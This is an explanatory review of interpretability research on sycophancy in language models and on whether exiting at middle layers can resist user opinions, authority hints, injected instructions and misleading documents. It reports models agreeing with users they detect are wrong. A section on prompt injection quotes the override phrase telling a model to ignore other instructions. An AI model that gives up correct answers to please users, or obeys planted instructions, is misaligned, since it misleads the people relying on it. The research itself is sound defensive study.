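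$$\bar\Delta_l=\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}}-\Delta_{\text{opinion}}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the logit of the original answer minus that of the user's answer. Suppose the original answer leads by 4 without the opinion and trails by 2 with it. If patching a layer brings the lead back to 1, the result is $3/6 = 0.5$, so the patch has undone half of the opinion's effect.

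The control prompts swapped the letters of two options and stated no opinion, so the correct letter still changed but nothing in the prompt was misleading. In Llama 3.1 8B, patching had almost no effect on the control before layer 17 and a large effect from there on, which indicates that the answer reaches the final token at that layer. With an opinion in the prompt, patching began to have an effect around layer 12, so the opinion reached the final token about five layers before the answer did.

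The logit lens results fit this account. Up to layer 16, each of the four options had a probability of about 25%, with or without the opinion, so a confidence rule would not stop at these layers. From layer 17 on, the first option to rise in probability is, on average, the user's, so an early exit would probably return the wrong answer sooner. Chen and colleagues did not test this. A better decoder might not help much either, because the patching results suggest that the answer has not yet reached the final token. It may already be present at the answer options' tokens, but an exit reads only the final token.

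Chen and colleagues traced the opinion to a small set of attention heads before layer 17. Switching off a few of them removed most of the sycophancy in Llama and barely changed accuracy on questions without an opinion. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the signal was spread over more heads. Eight of Llama's ten most important heads stayed the same when the user described the answer without naming it, for example by calling hydrogen the lightest element. These heads scored low on tests for induction heads, so they seem to differ from the false induction heads in GPT-J. They also act too early for an exit to skip them.

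When the challenge was one such as "Are you sure?", which suggests no alternative answer, only four of the ten heads stayed the same. Several of the others appeared to suppress the model's original answer. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied the same kind of challenge and found the most useful heads in the middle layers. They trained probes to predict whether a model would give in, then shifted the heads' outputs away from the direction the probes had learned. The share of right answers that the model abandoned fell from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama 3.2 3B, but only from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma 3 4B.

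A model may detect that the user is wrong and agree anyway. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, found attention heads in twelve open models that signal a false statement, both when the model judges the statement on its own and when a user presses it to agree. Silencing these heads in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while factual accuracy hardly changed. This is good evidence that the model detects the error, but an early exit also needs the correct answer, and ruling out one of four options doesn't identify it.

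### A doctor's wrong hint

The closest match to "right in the middle, wrong at the end" comes from a test on medical exam questions. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) placed a wrong hint after the answer options and attributed it to one of four people, from a first-year medical student to a board-certified physician. With the physician's hint, accuracy fell to 15% for Llama 3.1 8B, 29% for Qwen3 8B and 34% for Gemma 2 9B. The student's hint lowered accuracy far less. The size of the drop is uncertain because the paper reports a starting accuracy of about 60% but also describes the test as limited to questions the models had answered correctly, which would make the starting accuracy 100%.

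The hinted answer stayed ahead of the correct one by at least 0.05 in probability from layer 17 of 32 onward in Llama, layer 28 of 42 in Gemma and layer 29 of 36 in Qwen. In Gemma, predictions before layer 28 were nearly the same with and without the hint. Probes trained on runs without the hint identified the correct answer letter in runs with it more than 90% of the time, but their accuracy fell to about 5% after layer 28 on questions where Gemma gave the hinted answer.

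A probe on Gemma's activations just before layer 28 might therefore recover the right answer without running the last third of the network. Joswin and colleagues did not test early exit, and the probe would need to be trained on similar questions.

The probes do not establish their conclusion that the late layers erase the correct answer. Guessing among four letters gives 25% accuracy, so the probes' 5% accuracy means that they were reading another letter, presumably the hinted one. A probe trained on runs where the model is about to answer correctly may simply learn to read the letter the model is about to give. Training new probes on runs with the hint would better test whether the correct answer survives elsewhere in the vector.

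To get causal evidence, they calculated how the hint changed the final token's vector on each question and added that change to the run without the hint. This switched 63–82% of answers to the hinted letter. Adding the average change across all questions instead switched at most 7%. They interpret this as ruling out simple corrections based on a single direction. But the hinted letter varied between questions, so changes towards A, B, C and D may largely have canceled out in the average.

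The position of the hint may explain part of the contrast with Wang and colleagues' results. A token can attend only to earlier tokens, so an opinion at the beginning can affect how the model processes the question and options, while a hint at the end cannot. Even so, *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that moving an authority's claim from the start to the end of the prompt raised sycophancy in all five models tested, by up to 9.9 percentage points.

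The studies also disagree about how much authority affects models. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the user's claimed expertise changed each model's agreement rate by at most 4.4%. Joswin and colleagues point out that those users described their own skills, often in a field unrelated to the question, whereas the hints in the Joswin study came from people with recognized medical credentials. If such credentials have a larger effect, an exit threshold calibrated on ordinary users' opinions may fail on a claim attributed to an expert.

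### Injected instructions

A *prompt injection* is text meant to make a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the intended ones. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens could help detect such attacks. They ran Pythia 12B on nine tasks, with and without an added message telling the model to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer.

For each prompt, they recorded the log-probability of every possible answer at every layer, which they call the *prediction trajectory*. They then fitted standard outlier detectors to trajectories from normal prompts, without any examples of attacks. The last two columns of the table give the AUROC, which is the probability that a detector rates a random injected prompt as more unusual than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5.

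| Task | Accuracy: normal → injected | Trajectory detector | Single-layer detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 67.1% → 0.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SST-2 | 82.9% → 49.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Challenge | 43.5% → 24.7% | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| ARC-Easy | 72.8% → 31.7% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| SciQ | 95.5% → 62.6% | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The single-layer detector measures how far a prompt's middle-layer vector lies from those of normal prompts. It did about as well as the trajectory detector overall, and clearly worse on only one of the nine tasks, so the attack can often be detected without following the prediction through the layers. Every injected prompt contained almost the same sentence, so these results provide little evidence about attacks with varied wording.

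Detection and early exit use the same layer-by-layer predictions but have different requirements. A detector only needs the predictions to follow an unusual trajectory, even if the wrong answer ranks first at every layer, and it can use all the layers before raising an alarm. Early exit needs the right answer to rank first at some layer and a rule that stops there. A good detector could therefore trigger the zero-shot fallback, or a refusal to answer, on prompts that no early exit could correct.

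Halawi and colleagues tested early exit in a preliminary analysis of GPT-NeoX on eight tasks. They began each prompt with an instruction to ignore previous instructions and output "NONE". Stopping at layer 20 of 44 gave higher accuracy than running the whole model, and sometimes higher than the model's accuracy without demonstrations.

This is the most direct evidence that early exit can help against injected instructions, but it comes from one model and one attack. If Halawi and colleagues compared only the task's own labels, as in their main experiments, "NONE" could never count as the answer, and the test measured how much the attack disturbed the ranking of those labels. The halfway limit that Wynn and colleagues use would also rule out exiting at layer 20 in this model.

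Results from later work on retrieved web pages are less favorable. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick the best of four sources for a query, then added to one source an instruction to prefer it. In Llama 3, Qwen 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, a few *decision heads* in the middle layers copied whichever option they attended to, and the instruction redirected their attention. The most important head in Llama 3 was in layer 17, close to where Chen and colleagues and Joswin and colleagues found the wrong answer emerging in Llama 3.1.

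### Documents that contradict the model's memory

Sun and colleagues found the same mechanism when passages argued for a wrong answer to a factual question by appealing to logic, credibility or emotion. Attention heads in earlier layers attended to keywords in the passage and changed the vectors at the answer options. The decision heads then attended to the wrong option and copied it.

To test this, they restored only the attention pattern of Llama's layer-17 head to what it had been without the passage. The correct option's probability rose by an average of 42.1 percentage points, compared with 47.3 when they restored the head's entire output. Most of the false passage's effect through this head therefore came from changing which tokens the head attended to.

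Before layer 17, the final token's vectors showed little sign of which option the model would choose. After it, they formed four clusters, one for each option. Sun and colleagues looked at only the three directions that captured most of the variation, so the answer could appear earlier in other directions. Still, these results suggest that the passage influences the choice while the model is making it. An exit after layer 17 would come too late to prevent this, and one before it would probably yield no answer, though Sun and colleagues tested neither.

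A small trained correction to how the decision heads match queries with keys raised accuracy with false passages by 12 to 41 points and preserved about 95–96% of the choices the models made without those passages. Against injected instructions, the correction made models choose the promoted source 29 to 47 points less often, but it also changed more of their choices on clean prompts, preserving only 68–82%.

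Memory and context can also compete through separate heads. Sun and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ortu and others that found one set of heads that supports the remembered fact and another that supports a contradictory claim in the prompt. If the second set acted later, exiting between the two could favor the remembered fact. Wang and colleagues cite similar work on the capitals of countries and caution that its findings may not apply to other kinds of knowledge.

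### When the document is right

Favoring a model's memory helps only when that memory is right. Suppose a minister resigned after the model's training ended, and a retrieved news article names the successor. The model remembers the old name, possibly with high confidence. An early exit that stopped the article from influencing the answer would then make a right answer wrong, and raising the confidence threshold might not prevent this.

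In the simplest case, the full model always follows the document and the early exit always follows memory. Exiting early gains when memory is right and the document wrong, and loses when the document is right and memory wrong. If memory is right on a share $m$ of questions and the document on a share $r$, the net gain in accuracy is

$$P(\text{only memory right})-P(\text{only document right})=m-r.$$

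If the model's memory is right 60% of the time and the documents are right 90% of the time, exiting early lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points. People usually supply documents because they expect them to be more reliable than the model's memory, and in those cases this protection does more harm than good.

Evidence on the reverse case is indirect. When Genadi and colleagues asked Gemma 3 4B whether it was sure, 21% of all its answers changed from right to wrong and 11% from wrong to right. A defense that removed every effect of the challenge would prevent both kinds of change, for a net gain in accuracy of about 10 percentage points. A document that contained the correct answer would presumably correct many more answers than a vague challenge does, so blocking its influence could lower accuracy overall.

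Models also seem to rely more on context when their own answer is wrong. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, suggested wrong answers to six models. In 23 of 24 comparisons, the models adopted the suggestion more often on questions they had originally got wrong than on those they had got right. If the same holds for correct documents, context influences the model most where the model most needs it, and a fixed exit layer would block this helpful influence along with the harmful kind.

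### Written reasoning

The experiments on layers mostly examine a single token, such as the letter of an answer, but a model that reasons in writing may produce hundreds of tokens before it answers. If it writes a false claim, later tokens can attend to that claim from the first layer onward, so exiting early at a later token does not remove it.

In an example from Joswin and colleagues, Qwen3 8B was given the case of a newborn whose diapers smell of caramel, which points to maple syrup urine disease. Without a hint, the model answered thiamine. After a physician's hint in favor of another option, it wrote that the smell suggested phenylketonuria, a different disease, and chose a treatment to match. By the time it answered, the choice followed from the written diagnosis, so every layer from which an answer could be read might have favored the wrong one.

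In one example, Gemma 2 9B worked out the right laboratory values in its written reasoning both with and without the hint, but with the hint it chose an option that contradicted them. An early exit at the answer token has a better chance of giving the right answer in this case, because the text before it still supports the right option.

Even if early exit worked well on single tokens, it could give limited protection over a long response. Suppose a model writes 20 reasoning steps, each with an independent 5% chance of adopting the user's error, and never corrects itself. The error would then enter 64% of responses. If early exit halved the risk at each step, the error would still enter 40%.

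Reasoning can also reduce sycophancy without early exit. The next table shows how often the models in Feng and colleagues' study switched from a correct answer to a suggested wrong one when they answered directly and when they reasoned in writing.

| Model | User's suggestion: direct → reasoning | Professor's suggestion: direct → reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.3% → 8.2% | 83.9% → 20.7% |
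| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5% → 25.1% | 50.7% → 18.4% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% → 1.3% | 21.8% → 11.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% → 17.2% | 16.0% → 25.1% |

Reasoning helped five of the six models, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave in more often. The newest of the six dates from 2025, so current models may behave differently.

Feng and colleagues also applied the tuned lens at ten points along the written reasoning of three open models. In some responses, the preference for the suggested answer grew as the model wrote, and in others it faded. They grouped the responses by final answer, which partly determines the direction of these changes, but the readings still show that the preference can shift gradually. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) reports something similar for reasoning models. Probes predicted sycophancy from the prompt alone with 55–68% accuracy, and accuracy rose by 8 to 18 percentage points during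 the reasoning.

A system that exits early therefore has to choose which tokens to exit on. Exiting on every token would weaken the reasoning that often corrects the error, since the middle layers of ordinary models produce poor text, while exiting only on the final answer would leave any false claims in the reasoning untouched. The zero-shot fallback avoids both problems if the system discards the reasoning along with the misleading context, but the model then has to generate a complete second response, which could roughly double the compute used for generation.
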